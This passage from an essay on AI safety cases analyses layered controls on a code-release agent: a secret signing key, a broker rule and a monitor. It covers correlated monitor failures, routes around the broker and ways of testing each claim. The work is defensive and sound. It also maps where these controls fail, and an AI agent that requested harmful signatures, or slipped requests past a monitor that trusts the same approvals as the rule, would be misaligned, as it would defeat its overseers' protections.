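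The company now adds two behavioral controls. A rule in the broker rejects files that fail certain checks, and misses 10% of harmful requests. A monitor then reviews each request and can block it, and misses 17%. The expected number of harmful files signed in a year is

N × h × r × c

where N is the number of runs, h is the rate of harmful requests per run, r is the share of harmful requests that the rule misses, and c is the share of those that the monitor also misses.

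If the two controls fail independently, c is 17% and the result is 50,000 × 0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.17 = 0.085 a year, or about one harmful file every 12 years. If the monitor misses everything the rule misses, c is 100% and the result is 0.5 a year, or one every two years.

| Controls | Harmful files signed per year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Secret key only | 5 | 99% |
| Secret key and rule | 0.5 | 39% |
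| Secret key, rule and monitor, failing independently | 0.085 | 8% |
| The same, but the monitor misses 40% of what the rule misses | 0.2 | 18% |
| The same, with complete overlap | 0.5 | 39% |

The last column assumes that harmful requests occur independently of one another. If other controls already stop every request the monitor catches, the monitor adds nothing, even though it catches 83% of harmful requests when tested alone.

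The rule and the monitor could plausibly fail on many of the same requests. Suppose the rule checks that an employee approved every change in the file, and the monitor checks that the agent has authority to publish it. If a hurried employee approves harmful code, both checks pass because of that approval. Of the five harmful requests a year, 4.5 might contain unapproved changes, which the rule blocks, while the other 0.5 contain harmful changes that someone approved. A monitor that relied on the approval could miss all of the approved requests and only a few of the unapproved ones, and still have an overall miss rate of 17%.

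The company can measure c by planting harmful requests that satisfy the rule and counting how many the monitor misses. Testing the monitor on harmful requests in general would give the 17% figure, which is correct to use in the formula only if the failures are independent.

### The case rewritten

No realistic evidence could establish the original top claim, that the agent will not cause a harmful release to reach the public. The company could instead claim that the release process signs, on average, no more than one harmful file in ten years. This limit is far looser than the one in the RobotCorp draft, so it would be acceptable only if most harmful releases did modest damage. Below the top claim, the case needs separate claims for each safeguard.

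| Claim | Kind of control | How to test it | A defeater to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot obtain the signing key | Confidentiality | Check the design, and try to extract the key through the agent | An old copy of the key exists somewhere the agent can read |
| Every valid signature passes through the broker | Behavioral, enforced | List every service that can sign, and try to get a signature without the broker | A forgotten second signing service still works |
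| The broker signs only files built from approved changes that passed their tests | Behavioral, enforced | Submit files that break each condition | The agent can edit the record of approvals or test results |
| The agent requests a harmful signature in at most 1 run in 10,000 | Behavioral, trained disposition | Study real runs and rehearsals that the agent does not recognize | The rehearsals are unlike real releases |
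| The monitor blocks most harmful requests that satisfy the broker's rule | Behavioral, outside the model | Plant harmful requests that satisfy the rule | The monitor trusts the same approvals as the rule |
| A harmful release reaches at most 1% of customers | Behavioral, enforced | Rehearse a withdrawal, and time the staff's response | The harm appears only after the first day |

Only the first claim is about secrecy, and the original testers' report still supports it. The new case also depends on this claim, because someone with a copy of the key could bypass the rule and the monitor. The company can therefore count on those controls only if the key stays secret. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the key leaks and someone uses it to sign one harmful file. This adds 0.01 to the expected total. With independent controls, the total is 0.085 + 0.01 = 0.095 a year, which just meets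 the target, provided that the company has ruled out any other way to obtain a signature.

To meet the target, the monitor can therefore miss at most 18% of the harmful requests that satisfy the rule. If its true miss rate for those requests is 17%, the company would need more than 5,000 planted requests to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 18%. Improving the rule would be more practical. If the rule missed 5% of harmful requests instead of 10%, the monitor could miss up to 36% of the rest. A test in which the monitor missed 17 of 100 planted requests would then be enough, because the 95% confidence interval would be about 11% to 26%.

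The rate of harmful requests also needs evidence. If the company examined all 50,000 runs in a year and found no harmful request, it could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 0.6 per 10,000, or three a year. Reviewers would have to examine the files closely enough to recognize a harmful one, and they might miss a hidden backdoor. The company should therefore not rely on the agent's disposition alone to reach the target.

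The claim about customers limits the damage from a harmful release rather than the number of such releases, so it does not belong in the calculation. It supports a separate claim about severity.

A safety case also needs to state when each piece of evidence stops counting. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) distinguishes evidence that is valid from evidence that applies to the system as it is now. If the release agent's model changed, for example, its old rehearsals would still be valid evidence but would no longer apply.

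Shajari proposes software that tracks these dependencies and reduces an agent's authority when the evidence for it lapses. For example, a trading agent may queue an order just before market conditions change and its spending limit falls. The software checks the order again when it is about to take effect, and rejects it if the agent's authority has changed since approval. The release agent's broker could similarly check an approval at the moment of signing. Shajari tested the design only in simulated trading scenarios, and does not claim that it prevents harmful behavior in general. But a company doesn't need special software to keep a list of which changes cancel which evidence.

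### Whether layers make the sorting unnecessary

Someone might object that this sorting is unnecessary because careful companies combine many safeguards. If a harmful action has to get past a hidden key, a sandbox, a rule and a monitor, it may not matter which of them limit knowledge and which limit action, and many safeguards do both. Lee and colleagues include two arguments of this kind in their classification. A layered argument shows that each layer meets its own criteria and that together the layers make the system safe. A barrier argument shows that several independent safeguards stand in the way of a harm.

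The reply is a good reason to install several safeguards. A company can do that without deciding what to call them, and this may be enough for an agent that can do little damage. But a safety case has to state how much protection the safeguards provide together, and that depends on which harmful actions each one blocks.

Suppose the company counted the key's secrecy as another layer of protection against harmful releases. With a 1% chance of a leak, it might multiply 5 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.17 and expect 0.00085 harmful files a year. But a harmful request through the broker can succeed without a leak. The leak is an additional route to harm, so the company should add its probability instead of multiplying by it. Even with independent controls, the correct figure is 0.095, more than 100 times higher.

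One of Lee and colleagues' examples has a similar weakness. An AI system that evaluates documents has four layers, and each meets its criteria. The organization has classified the system's risks and approved it, the system has passed fairness and robustness tests with more than 95% success, only approved users can change the model's parameters, and staff detect and log incidents within 24 hours. The example's conclusion is that the system is safe. But restricting who can change the parameters does not correct a bad evaluation by the unchanged model, and staff log it only afterward. If the model fails in 4% of cases, neither the access restriction nor the logging reduces that figure.

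Barrier arguments also depend on the barriers being independent, and the release agent's rule and monitor may not be. In their review, Lee and colleagues found that many safety cases do not specify how independent their evidence is. Adding layers does not solve this if every layer relies on the same approval. A layered safety case therefore has to state, for each layer, which harmful actions it can block and how often it blocks the ones that get past the other layers.
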